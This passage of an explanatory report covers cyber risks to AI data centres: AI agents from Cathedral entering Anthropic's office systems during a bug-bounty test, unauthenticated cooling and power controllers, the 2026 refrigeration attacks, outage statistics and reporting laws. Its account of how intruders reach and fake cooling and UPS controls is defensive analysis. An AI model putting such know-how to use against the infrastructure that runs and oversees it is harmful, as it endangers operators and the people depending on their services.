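An intruder may also start in a company's office software and look for a way into its cluster. In October 2026, Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. It was taking part in Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which lets outsiders test the company's systems and report what they find.

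The agents got in through third-party software for sales and administration. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models. Chowdhary (2026) notes in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that neither the software suppliers nor the flaws have been named publicly.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which contained business contacts and basic user-account records. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the source code or the model weights (the trained parameters). The company told the Washington Post that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked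 Anthropic in Just Hours*). It had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

The two companies disagree about what this means:

| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Agents found a way in within 12 hours | Several days of direct attacks on its own software had failed first |
| Importance | Weak business software can endanger the most advanced companies' infrastructure | Cathedral exaggerated the national-security implications |
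| Conduct | It kept access to data to the absolute minimum | Cathedral broke some programme rules and did not disclose everything it did |

Both have an interest in their own version, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic has a reputation to defend. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays the Post's reporting, also cites an outsider, Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition. He reviewed the report and concluded that Cathedral had found a significant problem. He said that connections to outside software are difficult for every company, but that Anthropic could have managed them better.

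Neither side reported access to the machines that train or run Claude, or to their power and cooling. An intruder who can read an employee's messages still needs separate permissions to submit a job to a cluster or switch off a server and, in a well-segmented company, access to a separate network.

An attacker could still use the office systems as a first step towards the cluster. Messages may contain passwords or describe how the cluster works, and contact details help an attacker write a convincing email to an administrator. Cathedral was working under programme rules, so its test cannot show how far a hostile intruder would have got with more time. That would depend largely on whether the cluster's administrators used separate accounts and devices, so that a stolen office login would not give access to the management plane.

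## Can an intruder take control of cooling and power equipment?

An intruder who reaches a data centre's control network can often change how the cooling and power equipment runs, because many controllers accept commands without checking who sent them. In October and November 2026, attackers remotely raised temperatures in refrigeration equipment, mostly in shops, across more than a dozen European countries. There is no publicly confirmed case of this at an AI data centre, where the controllers should be harder to reach than in a supermarket but staff would have much less time to respond.

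### From the office network to the pumps

Operators rarely connect chillers or batteries directly to the internet, so an intruder usually has to break in elsewhere first, for example by getting an employee to open a malicious attachment or by stealing a password from a maintenance company. The intruder then looks for a computer that can communicate with both the office network and the building's equipment.

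There are good reasons to connect some machines to both the cooling and power controls and other networks. The building management system (BMS) server may email alarms to staff or send energy figures to a reporting program. An engineer may use the same laptop for email and for adjusting controllers. Makers of chillers and UPSs often keep a remote connection to diagnose faults without sending a technician. An AI data centre may also have a message server through which the BMS exchanges readings and requests with IT programs.

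An intruder who takes over the BMS server can use the same screens as the staff, so they need little specialist knowledge to change a target temperature or stop a pump. On a flat network, where every device can reach every other, an intruder on any machine can also send commands directly to the controllers.

An intruder can sometimes reach UPSs and rack PDUs more directly. Many have a network card, a small computer with its own web page where staff check the batteries or switch sockets on and off. Both server administrators and building engineers use these pages, so an operator may put the cards on the IT management network. An intruder on that network could cut power to a rack without entering the OT network.

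### Why controllers accept a stranger's commands

Modbus, one of the oldest control protocols still in wide use, dates from 1979, when a controller was connected by cable to nearby equipment. The controller stores its readings and settings in numbered memory locations called registers. A Modbus message specifies a device, a register and whether to read or replace the value. The original format has no field for a password or signature, so the controller cannot check whether a message came from the building management system or an intruder's laptop.

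BACnet, a protocol for building equipment that ASHRAE published in 1995, describes each machine as a set of objects, such as a pump or a water temperature. Ordinary BACnet messages do not prove the sender's identity either. Neither protocol normally encrypts its messages, so someone who watches the network can learn what each controller does before sending anything.

Some controllers accept commands only from listed addresses. This may block a visitor's laptop, but not an intruder using the BMS server, because that server has to be on the list. A newer version of the protocol, BACnet Secure Connect, encrypts messages and requires each device to present a digital certificate. This doesn't stop an intruder who controls the BMS server either, because the server's certificate is valid. Many old controllers cannot run the newer version, and staff have to renew the certificates. If one expires,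 the BMS may lose contact with a working chiller.

### Loss of view, loss of control and false readings

Loss of view means staff cannot see what the equipment is doing, even if it is running normally. This loss led to the precautionary shutdown of the gas compression facility described earlier.

Loss of control means the staff's commands no longer work or an intruder's commands override them. The effect can be immediate, as when an intruder switches off a rack's power distribution unit. Staff who can still see accurate readings will at least notice the change and can go to the equipment.

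False readings are harder to deal with because staff see no reason to act. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran while replaying normal readings to the operators. The same deception may be possible with cooling. Food & Drink Business reports that the security company Claroty found flaws in two widely used refrigeration controllers, the Danfoss AK-SM 800A and the Copeland XWEB Pro. The flaws could have let an attacker manipulate the cooling while the system kept reporting normal temperatures. Both makers have issued fixes.

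AI data centres have an advantage here, because every accelerator measures its own temperature and reports it through the IT systems. An intruder who falsified the BMS's temperatures would leave thousands of other thermometers showing the truth. Operators can also check whether the readings are physically consistent. When a liquid-cooled rack is running steadily, its coolant warms by

ΔT = P / (ṁc)

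where P is the rack's power, ṁ is the mass of coolant flowing through it each second and c is the coolant's specific heat capacity. A 130 kW rack that receives 195 litres of water a minute, NVIDIA's recommended minimum, should warm it by about 9.6 °C. If the BMS shows a rise of 4 °C, at least one reading is wrong.

To pass this test, an intruder would have to falsify the readings for flow and both temperatures to match the power, which the IT systems can measure separately. The test must tolerate some sensor error and varying loads, so it would miss small changes. It also fails if the program takes every reading from one message server that the intruder controls.

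### How exposed is the equipment?

The most detailed recent figures come from Claroty's *State of CPS Security*, published in July 2026. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that run physical equipment.) It covers more than 750,000 devices at some of the world's largest data centres, including 174,577 that Claroty classes as infrastructure:

| Equipment | Devices | Directly exposed to the internet | One connection from an exposed system |
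|---|---|---|---|
| BMS | 39,335 | 266 | 5,410 (14%) |
| Power monitoring | 29,954 | 0 | 5,833 (20%) |
| PDUs | 6,486 | 14 | 2,668 (41%) |
| Cooling and ventilation | 3,695 | 1 | 1,204 (33%) |
| All infrastructure | 174,577 | 993 | 32,157 (18%) |

Fewer than 1% of the infrastructure devices were directly exposed. Claroty gives the share as 0.4%, but 993 out of 174,577 is 0.57%.

The 18% figure measures how many devices an intruder might reach in one further step after taking over a neighbouring system, not how many have been broken into. In its press release, Claroty (2026) describes these neighbouring systems as ones that make outbound connections, for example to a cloud service. A firewall that lets a server fetch updates does not necessarily let outsiders connect to it. An attacker would first have to take over that server, perhaps through a malicious download, and only then could try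 to attack the chiller or PDU next to it.

The four types of equipment in the table account for less than half of the 32,157 devices. The rest include physical security and fire protection equipment. An intruder who takes control of a door lock or a camera is a serious problem, but cannot use it to stop a pump directly.

Once inside, an intruder would often need no exploit. Claroty found that 88% of BMS devices and 86% of UPSs used insecure protocols. Only 800 BMS devices, or 1.2%, had a known exploited vulnerability, and if these were patched, most of the others would still accept unauthenticated commands. Firmware was outdated on 40% of BMS devices, 59% of power-monitoring devices and 23% of UPSs.

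These numbers need some caution because Claroty sells products that find and reduce such exposures, so alarming results are good for its business. Its tables also disagree. One lists 39,335 BMS devices, 266 of them exposed, while another lists 66,395, with 369 exposed. The totals for power monitoring are 29,954 and 30,610. Claroty doesn't explain the differences, though it may have used wider categories in some tables. Under either BMS count, less than 1% of the devices were directly exposed. The report has no separate figures for AI data centres, which are mostly newer and may have fewer old controllers.

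### Flaws in UPS cards and cooling controllers

Claroty's *New Research Reveals Vulnerabilities in Data Center Equipment* (2026), a June press release, describes flaws in two products that data centres use. One is a network card for UPSs made by Vertiv. According to Claroty's *Attacking UPS Network Cards to Take Down Data Centers*, the card had two flaws, each with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. One let intruders bypass the login, and the other let them run programs on the card.

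The other product is the Tracer SC+, a Trane controller that manages a building's heating, ventilation and cooling. Someone without an account could have taken complete control of it by combining several flaws. Trane Technologies' *Product Security* page lists the related Tracer SC and Tracer Concierge in the same advisory.

Both vendors fixed the flaws before Claroty published them, and there is no sign that anyone had used them in an attack. But as Claroty points out, updating a UPS or BMS controller requires planned downtime and carries some risk, so operators often put it off.

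Claroty writes that any compromise of a UPS "could mean complete operational disruption", which would be the worst case. The network card reports on the UPS and passes commands to it, while a separate controller inside the UPS runs the power electronics. How much damage an intruder could do depends on which commands that controller accepts. Many UPSs accept a shutdown command, which is useful during a long power cut, but an intruder could misuse it to stop everything the UPS feeds. To stop a whole site, the intruder would have to do the same to many UPSs.

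An intruder could also disable the batteries while the mains is working. Nothing would happen until the next power failure, when the servers and any pumps on that UPS would stop at once. Hackers used this method in Ukraine in December 2015. They reconfigured the UPS that supplied backup power to the control centres before cutting off electricity to more than 230,000 people, according to an account quoted in *Like Lightning from the Cloud*, a Black Hat conference presentation. The same presentation describes three critical flaws in Smart-UPS units from APC, another large manufacturer. In 2022, Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre responded to such flaws by advising organisations to find all their UPSs and make sure that none was accessible from the internet.

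A much larger UPS attack may have happened in 2026, but the evidence is weak. In April, the threat-intelligence company Vecert reported that Killnet, a Russian hacking group, had attacked Alpha Technologies, which supplies backup power systems, and a French data centre called STOR. According to Claroty, which relayed the report, the group took energy and monitoring data and claimed access to 120,000 UPS devices on 6,000 networks. Its screenshots appeared to show the location and status of equipment.

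A screen that shows a UPS's status does not necessarily let the viewer switch it off. Claroty calls the incident a significant breach, but its account cites only Vecert and mentions no UPS that stopped working. Groups like Killnet seek publicity, so they have a reason to exaggerate. If the claim is true, a break-in at one supplier would have opened a path into thousands of customers' networks.

### The refrigeration attacks of October and November 2026

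The first wave of attacks hit roughly 700 French supermarkets and some shops in Belgium and the Netherlands over the weekend of 10 and 11 October, according to *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers* (Kovacs, 2026). The attackers altered the settings of controllers that supervise a shop's freezers and chilled cabinets. Investigators first identified Danfoss models, then found that Copeland and Dixell controllers had also been affected.

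*Une faille de sécurité dans des réfrigérateurs*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that some cooling units blew out air at 50 °C and gives estimated losses of several million euros. *Frostbitten in France*, an analysis by Ellzey (2026) for the internet-scanning company Censys, also mentions fires. Freezers contain heaters that melt ice off their cooling coils. An attacker can warm the food much faster by keeping these heaters running than by switching the freezer off.

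The French government's cybersecurity team, CERT-FR, responded on 12 October with an alert, *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026). The team told owners to disconnect the controllers or filter access to them. Owners who suspected a break-in were also told to restore the factory settings, install updates, change passwords and check for unfamiliar accounts. By 15 October, the number of Danfoss controllers exposed to the internet in France had fallen by 71%, as Poireault (2026) reported in *France*.

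A second wave followed on Monday 2 November. Supermarkets in at least six countries reported warm fridges and freezers, according to Chan, Burrows and Hadjicostis (2026), in *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know*. A Swedish shop said attackers had set its equipment to 50 °C. Staff at a butcher's shop in Athens arrived at 4 a.m. to find a refrigeration unit set to 150 °C. A technician needed two hours to regain control, but the meat was unharmed. The butcher then switched off the unit's Wi-Fi.

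The most serious target was the Établissement français du sang (EFS), France's blood service. EFS (2026) said the attackers had broken into a company that supplied its refrigeration equipment and had changed the temperature and defrost settings of cold rooms at three sites. The rooms held blood plasma and samples. *Après les supermarchés, une cyberattaque menace les réserves de plasma* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that one target temperature went from −30 °C to 110 °C, although the room did not necessarily get that hot. EFS's monitoring and alarms detected the change. Staff regained control of some of the equipment, shut down the rest and moved its contents elsewhere. They lost no blood products.

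On 5 November, CISA, the FBI and three other US agencies warned that attackers were targeting refrigeration controllers worldwide. Their fact sheet lists fire, spoiled stock and shorter equipment life as possible effects. It also mentions "denial-of-view", in which operators cannot see current temperatures, according to IntelFusions' *US agencies warn hackers target refrigeration controllers* (2026). Neither the agencies nor anyone else has publicly identified the attackers.

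The Hacker News' *U.S. Agencies Warn Refrigeration Controller Attacks Could Cause Fires and Inventory Losses* (2026) gives Censys's figures for exposed devices worldwide, which Lake (2026), in *European Refrigeration Controller Exposure*, had tracked:

| Controllers | Exposed on 9 October | Exposed on 5 November | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danfoss StoreView | 3,004 | 708 | 76% |
| Copeland and Dixell XWEB | 3,708 | 2,420 | 35% |

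Another company, Forescout, found 12,976 exposed refrigeration services in 99 countries in October, as Ahmed (2026) reported in *12,976 Refrigeration Controls Found Exposed Online in 99 Countries*. This is almost twice Censys's starting total, possibly because Forescout covered more products and because one device can offer several services. A fall in exposure also does not prove that the remaining devices are safe. Disconnecting a controller keeps new attackers out but does not undo changes made by earlier attackers.

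The attackers did not need advanced methods. Chan and colleagues quote Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying the French fridges were connected directly to the internet with default passwords. Danfoss said most of the affected systems were older products that no longer received updates. Fixes for some other controllers had existed for months. Cooling Post reports that Claroty found 23 flaws in Copeland's XWEB Pro and used a compromised controller to manipulate real refrigeration equipment. Copeland issued new firmware in February 2026, and CISA's *Copeland XWEB and XWEB Pro* (2026) warned users that month. It is unclear whether the attackers used any of these flaws.

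### How data-centre cooling differs from a shop's freezers

The controllers themselves are similar. Both kinds supervise compressors, pumps and fans, and staff or suppliers manage them through a web page. Claroty's researchers found the same kinds of flaw in Danfoss, Copeland and Trane products, including ways to bypass the login and run unauthorised commands, according to Refindustry's *Danfoss, Copeland and Trane address controller security vulnerabilities*. The surroundings differ much more:

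| | Shop refrigeration | AI data-centre cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Access from the internet | Thousands of controllers directly exposed | Rarely direct: one of 3,695 cooling devices in Claroty's sample of large data centres |
| Main source of heat | Defrost heaters and the warm shop | The computers |
| Time before serious harm | Often hours | Seconds to minutes |
| Automatic protection | Little for the food | Chips slow down, then switch off |
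| Staff at night | Often none | Usually present |

If an intruder set the target temperature far too high, most data-centre chillers would stop cooling the water, because they cannot heat it. The accelerators would then supply the heat, and a 130 kW rack produces far more than a freezer's defrost heater. But overheating chips switch themselves off, so the likely result is an interrupted training run.

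The attacks show that outsiders can manipulate cooling at hundreds of sites within days, and that somebody is willing to do so for no obvious profit. They provide much less evidence about whether the same people could get through a data centre's firewalls. The break-in at EFS's supplier is the most relevant to data centres, because they also depend on outside companies to maintain their cooling and have to let those companies through their firewalls.

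### Why duplicate equipment may not help

Spare cooling units work well when they fail independently. If a hall needs one unit and has n, each with a probability p of failing during a heatwave, the probability that all of them fail is pⁿ. With two units and p = 1%, it is 0.01%.

If the units have the same software, one exploit can disable them all. Let q be the probability that an intruder reaches the units and uses a flaw they share. The hall then loses its cooling with a probability of

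q + (1 − q)pⁿ

If q is 0.1%, the probability that both units fail rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%. Adding a third identical unit reduces the risk from ordinary breakdowns a hundredfold, but the total risk only falls to about 0.10%. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared flaw, so buying more of the same equipment hardly helps. Claroty similarly warns that redundant hardware can give operators a false sense of security.

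An operator could buy the two units from different manufacturers. If each unit can carry the full load, an intruder would then need two exploits. The operator would have to stock two sets of spare parts, train staff on both products and follow two series of security updates. The protection fails if one BMS controls both units, because an intruder can use it to stop them with ordinary commands.

Connecting a rack to two separate backup power units (UPSs) protects it well if an inverter fails, but gives little protection against an intruder if both UPSs use the same model of vulnerable network card and the same password.

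### Containing an intruder

**Segmentation** is usually the first defence, because it can protect old controllers that will never receive another update. The operator puts the BMS, UPS cards and PDUs on separate networks and allows only the connections they need. Dividing the cooling plant into zones, each with its own control server, would also prevent one intruder from stopping every pump. However, the operator then has more firewalls to configure and more chances to make a mistake, and engineers can no longer reach everything from one screen.

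An operator can install a one-way gateway for readings that only need to travel outwards. Its hardware can send data from OT to IT but not back, so an intruder on the IT side cannot use a stolen password to send a command through it. However, this also prevents IT programs from setting a more efficient coolant temperature through the BMS. Suppose a site's cooling uses 20 MW and such adjustments would save 5% of it. At $70 per megawatt-hour, losing those savings would cost about $610,000 a year. Renting the GPUs in NVIDIA's example campus for one hour would cost at least that much, so avoiding one hour of downtime a year could cover the cost of the lost efficiency. Whether an attack is likely enough to justify the gateway is a matter of judgement.

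A one-way gateway would also block legitimate emergency messages from IT, such as the cluster manager's report of a coolant leak. The operator would need a separate, hard-wired signal for these.

**Controlled vendor access** is meant to stop intruders who come in through a supplier. A data centre can keep a supplier's connection closed until someone on site opens it for a particular job, require a second login factor and record the session. The supplier should reach only its own equipment. CERT-FR suggested limiting access to trusted addresses, but only as a temporary measure, and an intruder inside the supplier's network would be connecting from a trusted address. Strict access rules can delay a repair when the cooling fails at night. Operators can reduce the delay by having a tested emergency procedure and staff authorised to approve it.

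**Interlocks**, such as a temperature switch wired directly to a circuit breaker, limit the damage if an intruder gets past other defences. The switch must have its own sensor, because an interlock that relies on readings from the network will act on false ones. Its threshold must also be impossible to change remotely.

An interlock prevents damage but not an outage, and it can also trip by mistake. A false trip that stopped one rack in a 10,000-GPU training job would waste at least as much money as the single-server failure described earlier, which wasted $45,000 to $90,000. Staff also have to test interlocks regularly, which may mean taking equipment out of service.

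For pumps, a minimum speed can be better than a cut-out. An engineer can set the minimum in the motor drive and disable remote changes, so that the building management system can slow the pump but not stop it. At half speed, a pump in a closed loop moves roughly half as much liquid but uses only about an eighth of the power, because power rises with roughly the cube of the speed. Half the flow might not cool the chips at full load, but it would give them more time to slow down and staff more time to respond. The drive still needs a physical emergency stop, because a pump that keeps running can make a leak worse.

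**Local control** lets staff who suspect an intruder in the BMS disconnect it and leave each CDU to regulate its own pumps and temperature. The machines no longer coordinate, so the plant uses more energy and may handle sudden changes less well. If the intruder has already altered the local controllers' settings, disconnecting the BMS does not correct them, so staff also need protected copies of the correct settings.

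**Manual operation** is the last resort. Many pumps and fans have a switch that bypasses the automatic controls and runs the motor directly. If the switch is wired properly, no network command can override it, but someone has to walk to each machine. Ten technicians taking two minutes per panel would need eight minutes to switch over 40 pumps, which is too slow to save a fully loaded liquid-cooled cluster whose coolant has already stopped. Staff would have to reduce the computing load first, then use manual control to restore cooling and restart the machines in stages.

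An operator can prepare for an attack on the cooling and power controls by running part of the plant by hand during planned maintenance. This takes staff time and may require lowering the computing load for several hours. The operator must also employ enough people who know the equipment, although the main attraction of automation is that a site needs fewer of them.

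## How often do cyberattacks stop data centres, and what must operators report?

Cyberattacks cause only a small share of data-centre outages, but the worst of these outages last for weeks. In the Uptime Institute's latest analysis, operators attributed 45% of their most recent impactful outages to power problems, and no other cause, including information security, exceeded 14%. No publicly confirmed cyberattack appears to have stopped an AI data centre by disrupting its cooling or power. The record is incomplete, partly because many operators don't have to report attacks. EU law requires many data-centre operators to report serious incidents within 24 hours, but similar rules in the UK and the US are not yet in force.

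### What causes ordinary outages

*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) combines two surveys of operators with a log of outages reported in the news. In the first survey, from the second quarter of 2025, half of 754 respondents said their organisation had experienced an impactful outage in the previous three years, down from 74% in 2020. About one in ten of those outages was serious or severe, so roughly 5% of all respondents had experienced one that bad.

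In the same survey, 96 people gave the primary cause of their data centre's most recent impactful outage, and 45% named power, down from 54% a year earlier. Cooling, networks, IT systems, fire and information security each accounted for 14% or less of the answers. These figures are rough. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error for power would be about 10 percentage points, and 14% is only 13 people. Besides cyberattacks, Uptime's information security category includes wrong settings, access-control failures and disruptions that staff cause while installing patches. Uptime reports that outages in this category have increased.

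The second survey, from February and March 2026, covered all IT service outages, including those that began outside the data centre. It asked 403 respondents for the most common cause over three years. Networks came first with 23%, followed by power with 21%. Cyberattack was not a separate answer, but it appeared in follow-up questions, where people who had had a significant outage of a given type could name up to three causes:

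| Type of outage | Respondents | Most common cause | Named a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 122 | Configuration or change management (41%) | 9% |
| IT system or software | 74 | Firmware or software fault (53%) | 15% |
| Power | 129 | UPS failure (39%) | Not among the seven most common answers |

The percentages are shares of respondents, not of outages, and each cyberattack figure represents about 11 people. The power question is mainly about which equipment failed, so if an intruder switched off a UPS, a respondent might reasonably answer "UPS failure".

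Human error is much more common than any attack, but Uptime treats it as a contributing factor rather than a cause. Of 220 respondents, 92% said it had played at least a minor part in their significant outages, and about 30% called it a major contributor. The most frequent problem was staff not following procedures. Human error therefore overlaps with every other cause, including cyberattacks. For example, an intruder may get in through a password that an employee reused.

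Cyberattacks are more common among the worst outages. Uptime's news log for 2025 contains 122 outages, most often caused by damage to fibre-optic cables outside the data centre. Three of the ten it lists as most severe were ransomware attacks. The retailer Marks & Spencer lost online sales for 46 days, the carmaker Jaguar shut down manufacturing for five weeks, and the technology distributor Ingram Micro had to stop processing orders. All three attacks hit business systems, and none is described as affecting a data centre's cooling or power. The same list includes the 11-hour cooling failure that stopped CME's markets.

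Rare but long outages can account for much of the total downtime. Suppose cyberattacks cause 5% of outages, but those outages last 20 times as long as the others. They would account for about half of all the hours lost (100/195). An operator who looked only at the number of outages would spend too little on recovering from attacks.

None of these figures covers AI data centres separately. Donnellan and colleagues explain that how often these sites fail, and why, is not well understood because most opened only recently and their designs vary widely. Some builders worked quickly and used designs like those of cryptocurrency mines, with little backup equipment. More recent evidence suggests that operators are choosing more resilient designs, such as Tier III. The surveys are therefore a starting point for estimating the risk at an AI site, but the true rate could be higher or lower.

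### Has a cyberattack stopped an AI data centre?

No widely publicised, crippling cyberattack had taken an AI data centre fully offline as of 15 January 2026, according to Cyolo's *Why AI Data Centers Are Becoming the Next Critical Infrastructure Target* (2026). Cyolo sells secure remote access to industrial equipment, and the claim is more credible because a dramatic example would have helped the company sell its product. The claim does not rule out attacks that stopped part of a site or that nobody disclosed.

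The statement still appears to be true as of early December 2026. Beget is an ordinary hosting company, the Ray hijackers mostly wanted the clusters to keep running, and Cathedral did not report reaching Anthropic's clusters. The refrigeration attacks hit shops and a blood service.

The American Security Project reports that in 2024, hackers associated with Ukraine's security service claimed to have virtually destroyed a data centre used by Russian military, energy and telecommunications companies. This is the attackers' own claim, made during a war, and nothing in the account suggests that the site was an AI data centre.

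The best-documented attacks on large cloud sites were physical. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes caused temporary outages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), but they should not be counted as cyberattacks. They also left visible damage, whereas a chiller stopped by an intruder looks much like one that has broken down.

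The absence of a confirmed case sets only a loose limit on the risk. If each site suffers such an attack at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in N site-years is

exp(−λN)

This chance falls to 5% when λN is about 3, so a clean record over N site-years rules out rates above roughly 3/N with 95% confidence. For example, 100 large AI data centres operating for two years would give 200 site-years and an upper limit of 1.5% a year. If only half of such attacks became public, the limit would double to 3%, or three attacks a year among the 100 sites. The calculation assumes that attacks are independent, but a flaw in widely used cooling controllers could expose many sites at once.

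### Why the public record is incomplete

Operators have little reason to publicise an attack that customers did not notice. Uptime rates the accuracy of public outage reports as "poor". Its most accurate records come from members who share them under a nondisclosure agreement, and its surveys are anonymous. Data-centre companies also exchange warnings through the Information Technology Information Sharing and Analysis Center (IT-ISAC), an industry group, but this does not produce a public list of incidents.

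Outages at AI training sites are especially easy to miss. Uptime's news log includes only outages that noticeably affect end users, and few outsiders would notice that a training run had stopped. Some AI companies, such as Meta and Reflection, have published their interruptions, but usually months later and to explain their engineering.

Even the operator may not know what caused a shutdown. Brookhaven's staff, for example, could not immediately explain their cooling failure. A maintenance mistake or a mechanical fault can lead to the same emergency shutdown as an attack, according to Cyolo. Staff restore the cooling before they investigate, and a restart can erase evidence from a controller that keeps few logs. Operators may therefore record some attacks as breakdowns, particularly if nobody looks for an intruder.

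Other errors make the threat look larger than it is. Attackers and security companies both have reasons to exaggerate, and opinion surveys can add to the impression. The American Security Project cites one in which 61% of data-centre professionals named physical security as a leading threat, up from 40% in 2024. The survey measures concern, not the number of attacks, and concern may have risen because of a few well-publicised events.

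These errors are difficult to adjust for because some make the estimates too high and others make them too low. The most useful evidence would come from operators who had to report every serious incident to an organisation that has no products to sell.

### The EU's NIS2 directive

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires medium-sized and large companies that provide data-centre services to report significant incidents. The EU adopted it in 2022, and member states had until October 2024 to turn it into national law. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification.

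The directive defines a data-centre service as including the facilities for power distribution and environmental control, so it covers OT. The detailed rules from 2024 treat an incident as significant if the service becomes completely unavailable or is limited for more than an hour. They also include unauthorised physical access and data breaches that appear malicious. An operator does not need to prove that an attacker caused an outage before reporting it, so authorities can learn of a cooling failure while its cause is still unknown.

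NIS2 does not count an in-house data centre, which a company owns and runs for its own purposes, as a data-centre service. An AI company that trained only its own models in its own building might therefore have no duty to report an outage there as a data-centre provider. If it also rented out computing power, it could have to report as a cloud provider.

### The UK's bill

The UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This made them a priority for government support in an emergency but did not itself require them to report incidents. A bill that Parliament has not yet passed would impose that duty. Clause 4 of the original version, UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), would make data centres essential services under the country's existing cybersecurity regulations.

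The bill covers data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only the company that owns them, according to Gowling WLG's *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. Five of NVIDIA's current AI racks would exceed the lower limit, and about 45 would exceed the higher one. An ordinary site with 7.8 kW racks would need almost 130 of them to reach 1 megawatt. The bill would therefore cover practically every AI data centre in the country, including in-house sites that NIS2 leaves out. Such broad coverage is an exception for the bill, which Baker McKenzie's *UK Cyber Security Bill* (2026) describes as targeting the most critical services and suppliers.

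Operators would have to send the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre a first notification within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. TLT's *The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* describes these deadlines as close to those in NIS2. The existing regulations define network and information systems broadly enough to include any device that processes digital data automatically, so a programmable pump controller should count, as a server does.

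Capacity Media's *New UK cybersecurity bill targets data centres, MSPs & supply chains* explains that current regulations require a report only if an incident disrupts the service. Under the bill, operators would also have to report significant intrusions that have not yet disrupted anything, such as when an intruder gains control of the cooling but has not yet used it. These reports could warn other operators before an attack disrupts their own clusters.

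After the full report, a data centre would also have to identify customers the incident had probably harmed, tell them what had happened and keep them informed. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) points out that a real warning asking customers to change their passwords looks much like a fraudulent one. Operators can reduce the confusion by agreeing beforehand how they will contact customers and how customers can check that a message is genuine.

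The House of Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December. After the bill becomes law, the government must issue secondary legislation and codes of practice before the duties begin, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*. Baker McKenzie expected the full regime to be in effect by 2028.

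### US law

For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report cyber incidents to CISA (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). CISA encourages everyone else to report voluntarily. On 9 November 2026, it introduced a more detailed form that includes questions about whether the incident involved malware, an insider or deception of staff.

Data-centre companies already have some other reporting duties. Bloomberg Government mentions more than 50 state data-breach laws and disclosure rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The state laws mainly concern stolen personal information, so an attack that stopped cooling pumps without copying data would usually not trigger them. The SEC's 2023 rule gave listed companies four business days to disclose an incident after deciding that it was material to investors. A short outage at one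 site might not be material for a very large company.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 would fill much of this gap. Companies would have to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The Act's description of serious incidents includes disruption by denial of service, ransomware or previously unknown software flaws, whether the attack hits information systems or OT, which includes cooling and power equipment.

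The reporting duties depend on a final rule from CISA, which missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for issuing it. The White House has been reviewing the rule since 1 October 2026 and had not finished by 10 November. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, write that such a review can take up to 90 days, so this one could last until the end of December.

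The rule CISA proposed in 2024 would cover any organisation in the 16 US critical-infrastructure sectors that is too large to count as a small business, plus some smaller ones. Most operators of large AI data centres would probably be covered through the information-technology sector. They would have to report a substantial loss of data or service, a serious effect on safety, a significant disruption of operations, or a significant compromise through a third party. The final version may be narrower, because many companies asked CISA to drop the size test.

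| | EU (NIS2) | UK (bill) | US (CIRCIA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Before Parliament | Act passed, final rule pending |
| Data centres covered | Medium and large service providers, but not in-house sites | 1 MW or more, or 10 MW for in-house sites | Most large operators, under the proposed rule |
| First report | 24 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Further reports | 72 hours, then normally a final report after a month | 72 hours | When substantial new information emerges |
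| OT included | Yes | Yes, under the existing definition | Yes |

CIRCIA's reporting deadline starts running only when a company reasonably believes that a cyber incident has occurred. If staff assume that a chiller failed because of a mechanical fault, they have nothing to report. The rule would also add little to the public record because, as Fein and colleagues note, reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Confidentiality should make companies more willing to give details, but outsiders would depend on the summaries CISA published.

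Voluntary sharing also has legal problems. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats. It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress extended it only until 30 September 2026, according to the American Security Project. Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators were asking Congress in early November to renew it for ten years.

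### Should AI data centres be a separate critical-infrastructure sector?

In June 2026, the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, proposed that the US make AI data centres its seventeenth critical-infrastructure sector. A 2024 presidential memorandum lists the existing 16 sectors, such as energy and water, and gives each a lead agency. The president could add a sector by amending the memorandum. The think tank would include only sites with more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand for AI, the threshold in a 2025 executive order.

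The proposal rests partly on how widely other services now use AI. According to figures the think tank cites, 60% of critical-infrastructure operators have adopted AI, and federal agencies have more than 440 uses in which it provides the main basis for an important decision. An outage at one site could therefore disrupt hospitals, banks and government offices. But the figures do not measure how many organisations would have to stop work without AI, or how many could send their requests to another data centre.

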